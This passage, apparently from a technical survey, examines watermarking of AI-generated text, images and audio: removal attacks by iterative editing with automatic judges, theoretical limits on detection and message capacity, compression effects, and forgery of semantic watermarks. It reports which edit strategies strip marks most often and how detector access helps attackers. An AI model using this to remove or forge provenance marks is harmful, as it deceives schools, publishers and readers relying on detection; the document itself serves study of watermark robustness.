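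Harel-Canada and colleagues used 556 of these comparisons to fine-tune some of the automatic judges and scored two dozen judges on the other 239. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of approved edits that are good) with recall (the share of good edits that the judge approves). The best judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, had an F1 of 77.4%. Zhang and colleagues had suggested using the watermarked model itself as the judge. Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of only 41% when it graded the two texts in a single prompt, but 71% when the prompt included a list of the changes. A model that scored 94.3 on a public leaderboard for reward models had an F1 of 26%, so high leaderboard scores were not a reliable guide either.

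GPT-4o was too expensive to use at every step of a long attack, so the removal tests used InternLM, a reward model with an F1 of about 70%. People had judged about a third of the edits it approved to be worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that such mistakes compound. If 70.9% of a judge's approvals are correct, the chance of at least one bad approval in ten is over 96%. This calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent. It also overstates the harm somewhat, because the judge in the theorem's attack compares every new version with the starting response and can catch an earlier mistake, unless it is a kind that the judge consistently misses.

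Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest that a model can write well but judge badly because it learns mostly from finished texts and seldom sees drafts with criticism attached, so it may mistake fluency for quality. If so, checking could be harder than writing for a language model, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues assume. Zhang and colleagues repeated their assumption in slides from March 2025, a few months before Harel-Canada's study appeared at the ACL conference.

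The judges in these tests were models from 2024 or earlier, though, and none was a reasoning model. Harel-Canada and colleagues used o3-mini to trace texts but not to grade them, and they acknowledge that cheap reasoning models might judge well enough to sustain the attack. Some of the gap may never close, because no judge can agree with people more often than people agree with one another.

### How often the watermarks came off

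In the removal tests, Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a watermark as removed if the final score was less than two standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Ten volunteers then compared the originals with up to 20 successfully attacked texts from each pairing of watermark and edit. They judged the edited text at least as good in 117 of 289 cases. The table averages the results over the three watermarks.

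| Kind of edit | Watermark removed | Removed with no loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 26% | 2% |
| Single words where the model had most choice | 9% | 0% |
| Short spans | 24% | 11% |
| One sentence at a time | 50% | 25% |
| Several sections at once | 45% | 17% |
| Whole document regenerated | 8% | 6% |
| One sentence, then a consistency pass | 21% | 12% |
| Average | 26% | 10% |

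The headline figures of 26% and 10% give equal weight to every kind of edit, including single-word changes, which hardly ever worked without spoiling the text. An attacker would choose the most effective kind. In the most successful pairing, sentence-by-sentence editing removed the watermark from 74.7% of texts, or about 49% after adjusting for quality. The 49% figure is based on a review of 20 texts, of which 13 passed, so it could easily be 15 points too high or too low.

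The threshold of two standard deviations also makes the watermark easier to detect, because it allows a false positive rate of about 2.3%, far above the 3 in 100,000 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues aimed for. For one of the three watermarks, the average score fell from 5.3 to between 0.5 and 3.3, depending on the kind of edit. A detector with its threshold at z = 4 would therefore have missed a text with the average score after any of the seven kinds of edit, including those where Harel-Canada and colleagues counted most attacks as failures.

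Access to a detector also helps the attacker, who can stop when the detector's score is lowest. Harel-Canada and colleagues recorded the lowest score during each attack. Using that score instead of the final one raises the average removal rate from 26% to 36%, and the rate for sentence edits reaches almost 90% on two of the three watermarks. The volunteers reviewed only the final texts, so the quality of the intermediate versions with the lowest scores is unknown.

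Other features of the test make the attack look better than it was. Adaptive, the hardest watermark to remove, sometimes damaged the text badly before any attack. Its output averaged 16 grammar errors per text, compared with fewer than 4 without a watermark, and one response had more than 250, mostly from random capital letters. An edit can easily match or improve on such an original. Adaptive's results also suggest that some of a watermark's robustness may come from changes that readers would notice.

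Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a trade-off that an attacker would face even with a better judge. Larger edits move the text away from its starting point faster, but they are more likely to fail the quality check. InternLM approved about 80% of single-word edits and only 36% to 42% of edits that rewrote most of the document. A perfect judge would stop the bad edits that spoiled so many of the final texts, but it would also reject more edits and slow the walk down. We therefore can't infer from the 10% figure how an attacker with a perfect judge would fare.

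They also doubt that small edits can reach every good response. Stories like *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* might both answer a prompt well, but the stories halfway between them would probably be poor. This is a fair objection to the theorem's assumption that all good responses are connected. But an attacker who only wants to remove a watermark from the wording can keep the *Star Wars* story and reword it.

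### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would report how often an attack both removes the watermark and preserves quality in the same text, counting every attempt. Zhang and colleagues reported average detection scores, and average quality for successful cases only. Harel-Canada and colleagues came closer by multiplying the removal rate by the share of reviewed texts that passed, but they used a lenient threshold and a judge that was often wrong.

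A better test would fix the false positive rate at a level that a school or newspaper could accept, use the best kind of edit with a 2026 model as judge, and report how the results change as the number of edits grows. Comparisons by human readers would need a baseline, such as pairs of unedited responses to the same prompt, because people will sometimes prefer one of two equally good texts. The test would also report small losses of quality separately. Zhang and colleagues note that their definition of a successful attack can allow for such losses, and a student may well accept a slightly worse essay.

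Researchers could measure the mixing that matters for detection by starting one set of walks from marked responses and another from unmarked responses to the same prompts. The attacker needs only enough edits that the detector can no longer tell the two sets apart, even if another model can still easily trace each text to its source.

The test would also have to repeat the 2023 control, in which the editing model tried to write the texts by itself, because an attacker whose model can do that doesn't need to remove a watermark. This control gets harder to satisfy as small open models improve, and it may already fail for ordinary school essays.

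## How much a detectable mark must change the output

A watermark has to change what a model produces even if nobody attacks it. A detector can separate marked outputs from unmarked ones only if the two follow different distributions, and lower error rates require a bigger difference.

### The smallest possible change

For any one key, the detector flags some possible outputs and not others. Let F be the model's ordinary output distribution and G its distribution with the mark. If the detector has a false positive rate a on the same model's unmarked output and a miss rate b, the flagged outputs have a total probability of at most a under F and at least 1 − b under G. A style detector also flags the model's unmarked output, so the limit under F doesn't apply to it.

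The total variation (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of outputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. The flagged group alone already differs by 1 − a − b, so

TV(G, F) ≥ 1 − a − b

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference in another way. For each output drawn from G, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the output is under G than under F, then average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Merging outputs into groups can never increase this divergence, so it must be at least as large as the divergence between the two-way splits into flagged and unflagged:

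KL(G‖F) ≥ d(1 − b ‖ a) = (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/a) + b ln(b/(1 − a))

For a detector to have a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the total variation distance between the marked and unmarked output distributions must be at least 0.94. The KL divergence of the marked distribution from the unmarked one must be at least 0.95 × ln 95 + 0.05 × ln 0.0505, or about 4.2 nats per output. KL divergence adds up along a text, so a 200-word text needs an average of 0.021 nats per word. Lowering the false positive rate to 3 in 100,000 with the same miss rate raises the minimum to 9.7 nats, or 0.048 per word.

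The required changes are small. Suppose each word is an even choice between a green option and a red one. A mark that changes the output by 0.021 nats per word raises the share of green words from 50% to 60%. A detector that counts green words in a 200-word text, with its threshold set for 1% false positives, would miss about 28% of texts marked this way. Cutting the misses to 5% requires about 64% green words, a change of 0.039 nats per word. Marking each word independently therefore requires nearly twice the minimum of 0.021 nats per word in this case. Only a mark that treats the whole text as a single choice can reach the minimum.

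A mark can change the output distribution by a total variation of 0.94 without making the text worse. Suppose a model can write a million equally good essays on a topic, and the key limits it to 10,000 of them. The distribution changes enormously and the model loses variety under that key, but each essay is as good as before. Quality suffers when there are few good outputs, because the mark must then either steer the model towards worse ones or be detected less often.

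### A mark that reaches the minimum

These limits can be reached exactly. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors*, proved a bound for all f-divergences, a family that includes both total variation and KL. An f-divergence takes the ratio of G to F for each output, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result over F. The bound is

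D_f(G‖F) ≥ a · f((1 − b)/a) + (1 − a) · f(b/(1 − a))

Setting f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives the total variation bound above, and f(t) = t ln t gives the KL bound.

The best marked distribution multiplies the probability of every flagged output by (1 − b)/a and that of every unflagged output by b/(1 − a). With the error rates from the example, flagged outputs become 95 times as likely and unflagged ones about a twentieth as likely. Within each group, the relative probabilities stay the same as in the unmarked model.

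A provider can sample from this distribution without changing the model:

- Generate a complete output and run the detector on it.
- If the detector flags it, keep it.
- Otherwise, keep it with a probability of 1 in 1,881 (the ratio of the two multipliers), or discard it and start again.

This takes an average of 95 drafts per output, or about 32,000 if the false positive rate is 3 in 100,000. A provider that can retrain the model can instead reward it for flagged outputs and penalise it for departing from its original distribution. For this approach, He and colleagues worked out the reward size at which the best possible policy is the same optimal distribution.

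In tests on survey data, both methods came close to the theoretical minimum. The tests treated each row of a table as a possible output and used a classifier trained on random labels as the detector. An earlier method, which generates a fixed number of candidates and picks the one with the strongest mark, did not reach the minimum. The experiment confirms the formula in a setting where the outputs can be listed, but generating 32,000 drafts of an essay is still impractical. Practical text marks work word by word, which causes more divergence than the minimum.

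### Why distortion-free marks can still be detected

The minimum change needed for detection applies to each key separately, so it is compatible with distortion-free marks, which leave the output distribution unchanged only on average over keys.

A model describing the weather might choose "gray" or "overcast" with a probability of 50% each. The key is a coin toss that the generator and detector share, and the generator writes "gray" on heads and "overcast" on tails. Someone who doesn't know the result sees each word half the time, as they would without the mark, but someone who knows it can predict the word with certainty. For either key, the total variation from the ordinary distribution is 0.5 and the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A detector that flags a word when it matches the toss has a false positive rate of 50% and never misses a marked word, so this mark meets both bounds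 exactly.

In *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025), Tsur, Long and colleagues analysed this situation for a single word. Two observers, one with the key and one without, each guess whether a word is marked, when half of all words are. Each observer's success rate depends on a total variation distance. For the observer without the key, this is the distance between the ordinary distribution and the marked distribution averaged over keys. It is zero if the mark is distortion-free, so that observer can do no better than 50%. In the two-word example, the observer with the key is right 75% of the time, which is the most that any distortion-free mark on a single word can achieve with two equally likely keys. With k equally likely keys, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2k).

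The optimal mark from the previous section can also be distortion-free. If the key determines which 1% of outputs the detector flags, and each output is flagged under 1% of keys, then an output's probability, averaged over keys, is multiplied by 0.01 × 95 + 0.99 × 0.0505, which is 1.

For a distortion-free mark, the average KL divergence per key equals the mutual information between the output and the key. This can't exceed the entropy of the output, so the output in the example must also have at least 4.2 nats (about six bits) of entropy.

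Perplexity can't detect this kind of change. Averaged over keys, marked text is exactly as predictable under the original model as that model's own text, because the average loss of variety equals the average divergence from the original model.

### What repeated requests reveal

The "distortion-free" guarantee therefore holds for someone who sees one output and doesn't know the key. It is much weaker for someone who can repeat a request, because providers normally reuse one key and the coin lands the same way each time. In ten attempts, the marked model would write "gray" every time or "overcast" every time. An unmarked model would write the same word all ten times in only about one of every 500 such sets.

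Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much marks change a model's output in *SIMPLEMARK*. They sampled the next word from two open models 10,000 times for each of ten prompts, with and without a mark, and estimated the total variation distance between the two distributions. The distance was 46% to 57% for ArcMark and 51% to 65% for BiMark, two recent marks designed to be distortion-free on average. An observer who knew both distributions could easily tell them apart after a few samples.

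A reader of one essay would notice no change. A user who asks for ten alternative opening lines may get the same one ten times, unless the provider varies the key. An attacker can use repeated requests to learn which words the mark makes more likely.

### If no key may change the distribution

A stricter definition would require the model to keep its ordinary output distribution under every key. Kim and colleagues proved that such a mark has zero capacity, so it can't carry even one bit. In the weather example, each key would have to leave "gray" and "overcast" at 50% each. The word would then be independent of the key and the message, so it would give the detector no evidence of a mark.

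They therefore propose a budget, ε, which limits how far any key may move the distribution of the next word. When two words are equally likely, a total variation budget of ε lets a key raise the probability of one of them to at most 0.5 + ε. Each choice can then carry at most 1 − h(0.5 + ε) bits, where h(p) is the entropy, in bits, of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. The last column gives the theoretical minimum number of such choices needed for an eight-bit message, assuming an ideal code.

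| Budget ε | Probabilities under one key | Bits per choice | Choices for 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0 | impossible |
| 0.1 | 60% and 40% | 0.029 | about 275 |
| 0.2 | 70% and 30% | 0.119 | about 67 |
| 0.5 | 100% and 0% | 1 | 8 |

For small budgets, capacity grows with the square of ε, so halving the permitted shift requires about four times as many free choices in the text. The last row shows the distortion-free coin toss, which has full capacity and leaves the average unchanged, but each key completely determines the word.

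Kim and colleagues' own mark, SimpleMark, uses the key to assign a different code symbol to each of the 53 most likely next words. It then raises the probability of the word whose symbol the message requires, as far as the budget allows. In their measurements, the shift stayed within the budget even before correction for sampling noise. The budget applies to each word, so the total shift can still grow large enough to detect. A KL budget of 0.05 nats per word allows up to 10 nats over 200 words, just above the 9.7 needed for a detector that wrongly flags 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts and misses 5% of marked ones. Most texts would use less than the full budget, because the model often has few plausible next words.

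That lack of choice also means that SimpleMark, with a total variation budget of 0.05, could raise a word's probability from almost zero to 5%. Kim and colleagues limit this by never letting a word become more than 1,500 times as likely as before. In a model's reasoning on test problems, this cap applied to about 91% of words. The decoder must also rerun the original model on the text and its prompt, while a green-list detector needs only the key.

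Another test measured whether the marks made the model worse at solving problems. The counts below are for Qwen3.5-9B with an eight-bit message, and SimpleMark used a total variation budget of 0.05.

| Mark | Maths word problems solved (of 300) | Graduate-level science questions (of 198) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 272 | 110 |
| SimpleMark | 275 | 103 |
| ArcMark | 274 | 109 |
| BiMark | 279 | 94 |

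The model answered each problem once per mark, and chance alone could explain the gaps between scores, including BiMark's lower score on the science questions. Under a fixed key, ArcMark changed the next-word distribution far more than SimpleMark did, but it scored almost the same as the unmarked model. A large change under each key therefore doesn't necessarily reduce response quality. It matters more for secrecy and variety.

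### How many message bits fit

A mark that identifies a user or model version needs more entropy than one that only labels text as AI-generated. *Distributional Information Embedding* (Haiyun He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a text's words are drawn independently from one distribution, a distortion-free mark can't reliably carry more bits per word than the entropy of that distribution. The paper also constructs a mark that approaches this limit as the text grows longer. Allowing some distortion can raise the limit, because the provider may then choose a distribution with more entropy.

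The same group extended the result the following year. In *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026), they replaced independent words with a broader class of processes whose statistics stay stable over time, for which the limit is the average entropy per word. They also gave an exact formula for texts of any fixed length. If Q(x) is the model's probability of the output x, there are m possible messages and a is the highest acceptable false positive rate, the lowest possible error rate for a distortion-free mark is

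Σ max(Q(x) − a/m, 0)

summed over all outputs. An error means that the detector either misses the mark or reads the wrong message. The false positive rate has to hold for any unmarked text, whoever wrote it. The formula has the same form as the one in *PASA* for marks that survive paraphrase, but it counts individual outputs instead of classes of meaning, and the messages share the false positive allowance equally.

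If all N outputs are equally likely, the error rate reaches zero once N is at least m/a, where m is the number of possible messages and a is the false positive rate. The text therefore needs log₂ m bits of entropy for the message and log₂(1/a) bits for the false positive guarantee. An eight-bit identifier with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 needs 23 bits. Raschka's weather passage, with its 128 equally good versions, has only seven bits. Even with no message, the best possible distortion-free mark would go undetected in 99.6% of copies at that false positive rate.

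The formula also covers marks that distort the output. Each percentage point of distortion that the provider allows, measured in total variation, can reduce the miss rate by up to one point. Suppose a model answers a question about Germany's capital with the same sentence 99.9% of the time, and the false positive rate can be at most 1%. Without distortion, the detector misses at least 98.9% of marked answers. Allowing a distortion of 0.1 could reduce this to 88.9%, but only by replacing the usual sentence with something else about a tenth of the time, which harms the user if some of the replacements are wrong but not if they are all equally correct.

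### A correction to the proof for multi-bit marks

The 2025 paper also claimed to have found a mark that reached the lowest possible error rate for texts of fixed length. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (Huang, Tian and Narayanan, 2026) showed that the proposed construction doesn't always reach that rate, although the lower bound itself is correct.

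The counterexample has three possible outputs with probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95, two messages, and a false positive rate of 99%. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 0.455. The 2025 design used a small set of keys, and under one of them the common output stood for message 1 and the rarest output stood for message 2. Suppose that when the generator sends message 1, it pairs this key with the common output with probability q. Message 1 then fails at least 0.95 − q of the time. The key must be equally likely for both messages, since otherwise it would reveal which one was sent. The generator therefore also uses this key with probability at least q when it sends message 2. Under this key only the rarest output can deliver message 2, so message 2 fails at least q − 0.01 of the time. The average of the two failure rates is at least 0.47 for any q.

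The example shows only that the general claim was false, since the difference between 0.455 and 0.47 is small and nobody would use a detector with a false positive rate of 99%. Huang and colleagues then gave two constructions that reach the bound for any distribution, if there are at least as many outputs as messages. One uses a larger set of keys to cover every possible assignment of messages to outputs, so this example needs seven keys instead of four. The other adds artificial outputs to make the probabilities easier to divide, then maps them back to real ones. It is simpler to describe but can need many more keys.

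The optimum is therefore known, but nobody can yet use it for long texts. With 1,000 possible outputs and eight messages, the smaller of the two constructions needs about 10²⁴ keys. A provider could apply it one word at a time, but Huang and colleagues point out that combining the best mark for each word may not give the best mark for the whole text.

The 2026 paper by He and colleagues reaches the bound with a detector that makes some decisions at random. Their detector without randomness leaves a small extra error, which they describe as generally unavoidable. The constructions by Huang and colleagues have no such error for distortion-free marks, so the error comes from how He and colleagues group outputs, not from the lack of randomness.

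### Detectors that use no mark

In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit for style detectors, which work without a mark, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If TV is the total variation between AI and human text, then for any detector

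AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

This follows from the same inequality as before. At a false positive rate of a, a detector can catch at most a fraction min(a + TV, 1) of the AI texts. Averaging this maximum over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula.

If the total variation distance between AI and human text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, and a school that tolerates 1% false positives would catch at most 11% of AI texts. If the distance is 0.5, the AUROC limit rises to 0.875, but at 1% false positives the school could still miss almost half of the AI texts. The limit falls as models write more like people.

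Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that the total variation in this formula grows with the amount of text. Unless the two distributions are identical, a detector with enough independent samples from one source can become almost perfect. For example, suppose the only difference is a phrase that appears in 55% of AI texts and 45% of human ones. The total variation for one text is 0.1, and the best AUROC is 0.55. With 100 texts from the same source, the best AUROC rises to about 0.92, and with 500 it exceeds 0.99.

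This works for an account that posts hundreds of messages, but a teacher usually has only a few essays. Even with 100 texts, a detector in this example would catch only about a third of AI sources at a false positive rate of 1%. The samples also have to be independent and come from one source, and the human baseline has to fit the person under suspicion. If a student happens to favour that turn of phrase, each additional essay would make their writing look more like AI output.

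## Rate-distortion-perception theory and what re-encoding can discard

A mark that is easy to detect in a fresh output also has to survive compression. Phones, messaging apps and social platforms compress nearly every picture, recording and video they handle, mostly by discarding what people are unlikely to notice, and an invisible mark is designed to go unnoticed. Rate-distortion-perception theory, a branch of information theory, describes how few bits a codec needs for a given quality, and therefore how much it can discard.

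### Shannon's limit and the cost of realism

A lossy codec has an encoder, which turns a signal X into a short message, and a decoder, which turns the message into a reconstruction X̂. The rate is the number of bits in the message per sample, such as a pixel. In the 1950s Claude Shannon worked out the lowest possible rate for a given average error:

R(D) = min I(X; X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

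Here Δ measures the difference between the original and the reconstruction, usually as squared error, and E is the average. The mutual information I is the number of bits the reconstruction contains about the original. The minimum is over all ways of turning originals into reconstructions, including random ones.

A reconstruction with little error can still look unnatural. The decoder that minimises squared error outputs the average of the originals that fit the message, and averaging removes fine detail. This is why smoothing the gravel behind the red bicycle gave half the squared error of drawing new gravel. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, explain the blur in heavily compressed JPEG pictures the same way. When bits are scarce, the codec that minimises error drops the highest frequencies entirely.

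Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added a second condition:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

The new term d is a divergence, such as total variation or KL, between the distribution of originals and the distribution of reconstructions. R(D, P) is the fewest bits per sample needed to keep the average distortion at or below D and the divergence at or below P. At P = 0, the two distributions are identical, which is called perfect realism. With no limit on the divergence, the formula reduces to Shannon's.

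Realism alone requires no bits, because a decoder could ignore the message and show a random photograph from a library. Realism can require more bits or cause more errors when the reconstruction must also resemble a particular original. Suppose a source produces a 1 a tenth of the time and a 0 otherwise, and the encoder sends nothing. A decoder that always outputs 0 is wrong 10% of the time, but its output contains no 1s. To look realistic, it must output a 1 at random a tenth of the time, which makes it wrong 18% of the time. Blau and Michaeli proved that, for almost any distortion measure, perfect realism raises the required rate at some level of distortion.

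### At most twice the squared error

They also proved a limit on this cost for squared error:

R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞)

A codec can achieve perfect realism at the same rate with at most twice the minimum squared error. One way is to keep the encoder from the codec that minimises squared error, but use a decoder that draws a signal at random from all the originals that fit the message, according to their probabilities given the message. These draws have the same distribution as real originals, so realism is perfect. Given the message, the true original and the drawn one vary independently around the same average, each with a variance equal to the minimum error. The variances add, so the error doubles. Chen and Khisti call this method posterior sampling in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026).

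Perfect realism often raises the squared error to much less than double its minimum. For samples from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, the smallest possible squared error at R bits per sample is 2^(−2R). With perfect realism, Chen and Khisti's formula gives 2 − 2√(1 − 2^(−2R)).

| Bits per sample | Least squared error | Least error with perfect realism | Error with posterior sampling |
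|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.586 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

At 1 bit per sample, the reconstruction with the least error has a variance of 0.75. Multiplying every value by 1.155 restores the variance to 1 and raises the error from 0.25 to 0.268. The encoder stays the same, and the decoder alone sets the trade-off between fidelity and realism. At 0.5 bits, restoring the variance adds more error, and with no bits the decoder can output only a constant average or an unrelated random sample. The trade-off therefore matters most at very low bit rates, where codecs with generative decoders generate most of the fine detail.

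### Randomness shared by encoder and decoder

Rescaling gives each sample the right spread, but the sequence as a whole can still be unrealistic. At 1 bit per sample, a decoder that uses no randomness can produce at most 2ⁿ different sequences of n samples, far fewer than the source can. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Rate-Distortion-Perception Function*, therefore distinguish weak perfect realism, where each sample has the right distribution, from strong perfect realism, where the whole sequence does.

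Strong realism requires randomness, and the resulting squared error depends on who has the random numbers. If only the decoder has them, the lowest achievable squared error is exactly double Shannon's minimum (last column of the table). If the encoder and decoder share them, it falls to the values in the third column.

Chen, Yu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a random point on a circle of radius 1, for which the encoder may send one bit. If only the decoder has random numbers, the encoder can report which half of the circle contains the point and the decoder can pick a random point in that half, which gives an average squared error of 1.19. If both sides share a random angle, they can turn the dividing line by that angle, and the decoder can output the midpoint of the correct half. The random angle spreads the midpoints evenly round the circle, and the error drops to 0.73. Without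 the realism requirement, the decoder could choose a point inside the circle and reduce the error to 0.59.

The shared numbers resemble the key of a distortion-free watermark, which also gives its holders information that nobody else has.

Hamdi and Gündüz note that the shared random sequence must often be much longer than the compressed file, yet no neural codec they know of has reported needing one. They suggest that strong realism is too strict. A newer approach, algorithmic realism, requires outputs to pass a large family of tests that a computer could actually run. Weak realism is too lenient. It would accept a decoder that imitates fair coin tosses by producing only 010101… and 101010…, each half the time, because each digit on its own has the right odds.

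Chen, Yu and colleagues raise the deeper objection that people judge one picture at a time, while the theory measures realism over the whole distribution. If any point on the circle counts as natural, a decoder with two fixed points on opposite sides also achieves 0.73, with no randomness.

The theory is incomplete in other ways. Chen and Khisti report an exact solution for whole-sequence realism only when squared error measures distortion and a related distance between distributions measures realism. In *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, Stavrou, Serra and Kountouris (2026) recommend more work on limited randomness because real generative codecs use small shared seeds or deterministic decoders. Most of the exact results also assume independent samples, but pixels are not independent.

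### Why an ideal codec would discard an invisible mark

Watermarking researchers noticed the conflict with compression before this theory existed. *Strict Authentication Watermarking with JPEG Compression (SAW-JPEG) for Medical Images* (2011) says that an optimal compressor would discard the watermark immediately, so marks survive only because real compressors aren't optimal. *Robust Spatial-spread Deep Neural Image Watermarking* (2020) adds that compression and invisible marks compete for the same unnoticed part of the picture, so a mark that survives compression must slightly alter what people see.

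Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, extend the argument to neural audio codecs and conclude that a mark can survive only in the features a codec retains. *NeuMark* (2026) makes the same case and places its message in the codec's internal representation. Both papers argue from how codecs work, and connecting their arguments to the function R(D, P) is an inference that takes some extra steps.

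If an encoder sends the same message for a marked picture as for the unmarked version, the decoder's output does not depend on the mark, and no detector can do better than guess. If the two messages differ 5% of the time, the total variation between the decoded marked and unmarked pictures is at most 0.05. By the bound on detection in the previous section, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of the marked pictures.

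Real encoders are far from this ideal. They round thousands of numbers for each picture, and even a faint pattern changes some of the rounded values. The detector can add up these small changes. *ONRW* (2026), which proposes an image watermark, reports 61% extraction accuracy after compression by one neural autoencoder, so part of the mark can survive a learned codec too.

Rate-distortion-perception theory doesn't imply that an ideal codec would send the same message for marked and unmarked copies. Blau and Michaeli require a distortion measure that is zero only when the reconstruction equals the original, so even an invisible difference counts as an error. A codec gains nothing by transmitting an invisible mark only if the measure instead ignores differences people can't perceive.

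A realism requirement also makes the codec spread its bits across more components. Under Shannon's criterion, an optimal codec for Gaussian signals sends nothing about components whose variance is below a certain level. Chen and Khisti explain that when the realism condition is active, every component gets some bits, however faint. This seems to protect a mark hidden in fine texture.

The protection is very weak. For example, a signal might have a strong component of variance 1 for broad shapes and a faint component of variance 0.01 for texture. If a codec with perfect realism uses 1 bit per sample for the shapes, the formula for Gaussian signals gives the texture less than a thousandth of a bit. The decoder restores the texture to its normal strength, but its correlation with the original texture is about 3.5%.

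Compression shrinks a keyed pattern in the texture to 3.5% of its strength, while a pattern in the shapes keeps 87%. A pattern of a given initial strength is ten times easier to detect in the texture before compression, because there is less natural variation to hide it, but about 2.5 times easier to detect in the shapes afterwards. A mark in the texture that scored z = 10 before compression scores about 0.35 afterwards. To get back to 10, the provider would have to move the pattern to the shapes and either give it about 130 times the energy or spread it over 130 times as much content. People might well see a pattern with that much energy.

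This calculation treats texture and shapes as independent Gaussian signals and assumes a detector that adds up the pattern, so the exact numbers won't apply to real pictures. But it shows how a codec can allocate bits to every component and still remove a faint mark.

The result also depends on the distribution of images the codec is trained to match. A decoder trained on ordinary photographs will generate texture without the key's pattern, but one trained mostly on a single provider's marked pictures could learn the pattern and add it to everything it decodes, including real photographs. That would preserve the mark but cause false positives.

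A generative decoder can also invent detail in many different ways, so its developer could embed a new mark in that detail. The mark would show which codec had processed the file, but not whether AI had made the original.

### Marks in what the codec has to keep

A codec must preserve any information whose loss would noticeably change the content. If an image generator uses a key to decide whether a tree stands to the left or right of a house, a codec that moved the tree would make an obvious error. A mark in composition or meaning can therefore survive compression that completely removes a mark in the texture.

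Re-encoding usually leaves enough bits to carry a mark. A picture compressed to one kilobyte still uses 8,000 bits, while a reliable mark needs only about 15 bits of entropy. The mark survives only if some of those 8,000 bits describe something that depends on the key.

Brulec and colleagues tested where in a codec's internal representation a mark can survive re-encoding. They added patterns to the representation in EnCodec, a neural audio codec, converted the result to sound and encoded it again. At 24 kilobits per second, about 46% of a pattern trained to survive this process remained in its original direction, compared with 24% of a random pattern. When they shuffled the trained pattern among the codec's channels, the figure fell to 25%. All three patterns were the same size, so the trained one survived better because of its position. They also tested the mark on two codecs they had not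 used in training. Their detector still caught more than 96% of marked recordings after re-encoding with DAC, a neural codec, but only 7% after TiCodec.

The robust mark also reduced fidelity. PESQ scores speech quality by comparing a recording with its original, and its maximum is about 4.5. Speech with the new mark averaged 3.32, compared with 3.89 for EnCodec without a mark and 4.48 for AudioSeal, a mark that changes the sound wave directly. About half of the gap between the new mark and AudioSeal therefore comes from EnCodec itself.

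For pictures, the effect of a mark on quality depends on when it is added. Moving a tree in somebody's photograph to encode a mark would damage the photograph, and a close comparison would reveal the change. When a provider generates a picture from scratch, there is no original to damage. If both positions of the tree suit the prompt, the mark doesn't reduce response quality, although pictures made under one key will vary less.

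Neither the codec nor the theory gives any guarantee against someone who also changes the composition. Regeneration can change the composition, so it requires separate theorems about noise and repeated regeneration.

### Hiding data under a limit on realism

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation and Critical Transitions of Rate-Distortion-Perception Functions With Wasserstein Barycenter*, applied the theory to reversible data hiding. This technique hides a message in a picture in such a way that the recipient can recover both the message and the exact original. If X is the original and Y the marked version, the number of hidden bits per sample is at most

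max H(Y) − H(X) subject to E[Δ(X, Y)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_Y) ≤ P

where H is entropy. The marked version has to determine the original and the message together, so it needs enough entropy for both. With perfect realism, Y has the same distribution as X and therefore the same entropy, which leaves no room for a message. This resembles Kim and colleagues' zero-capacity result for text.

Suppose a tenth of a picture's pixels are black and the rest are white, and the embedder may change up to 10% of all pixels. Without a realism limit, the black share can rise to 20%, which allows 0.25 hidden bits per pixel. If a realism limit lets the distribution of black and white pixels shift by at most 0.05 in total variation, the black share can rise only to 15%, and the capacity drops to 0.14 bits per pixel.

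In tests on greyscale images, Chen, Niu and colleagues got better-looking pictures by adding the realism limit while hiding the same number of bits. A tighter limit gave better pictures but reduced the maximum number of bits they could hide. Squared error also fell. An extra constraint can't lower the smallest possible error, so the method they compared against was presumably not at its optimum.

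Their measure of realism is also much simpler than human judgement, since it uses only the difference between each pixel and the average of its neighbours. The recipient needs the marked file intact, so the calculated capacity doesn't allow for re-encoding.

### How closely a forger can copy a mark

A provenance signal can also fail when somebody plants a provider's mark on content that the provider didn't make. Some marks sit in the starting noise of an image generator. An attacker can use a different model to estimate that noise from a marked picture, then reuse it to make a new picture. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses rate-distortion theory to derive a limit on how accurate the estimate can be. It models the forger as a decoder that receives R bits of information about the true noise and reconstructs the noise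 with a model other than the provider's.

Let σ² be the variance of the noise, and let D_irr be the average KL divergence between what the provider's model and the forger's model would infer from the same picture. Their lower bound on the squared error is

D_min(R) ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I_pen))
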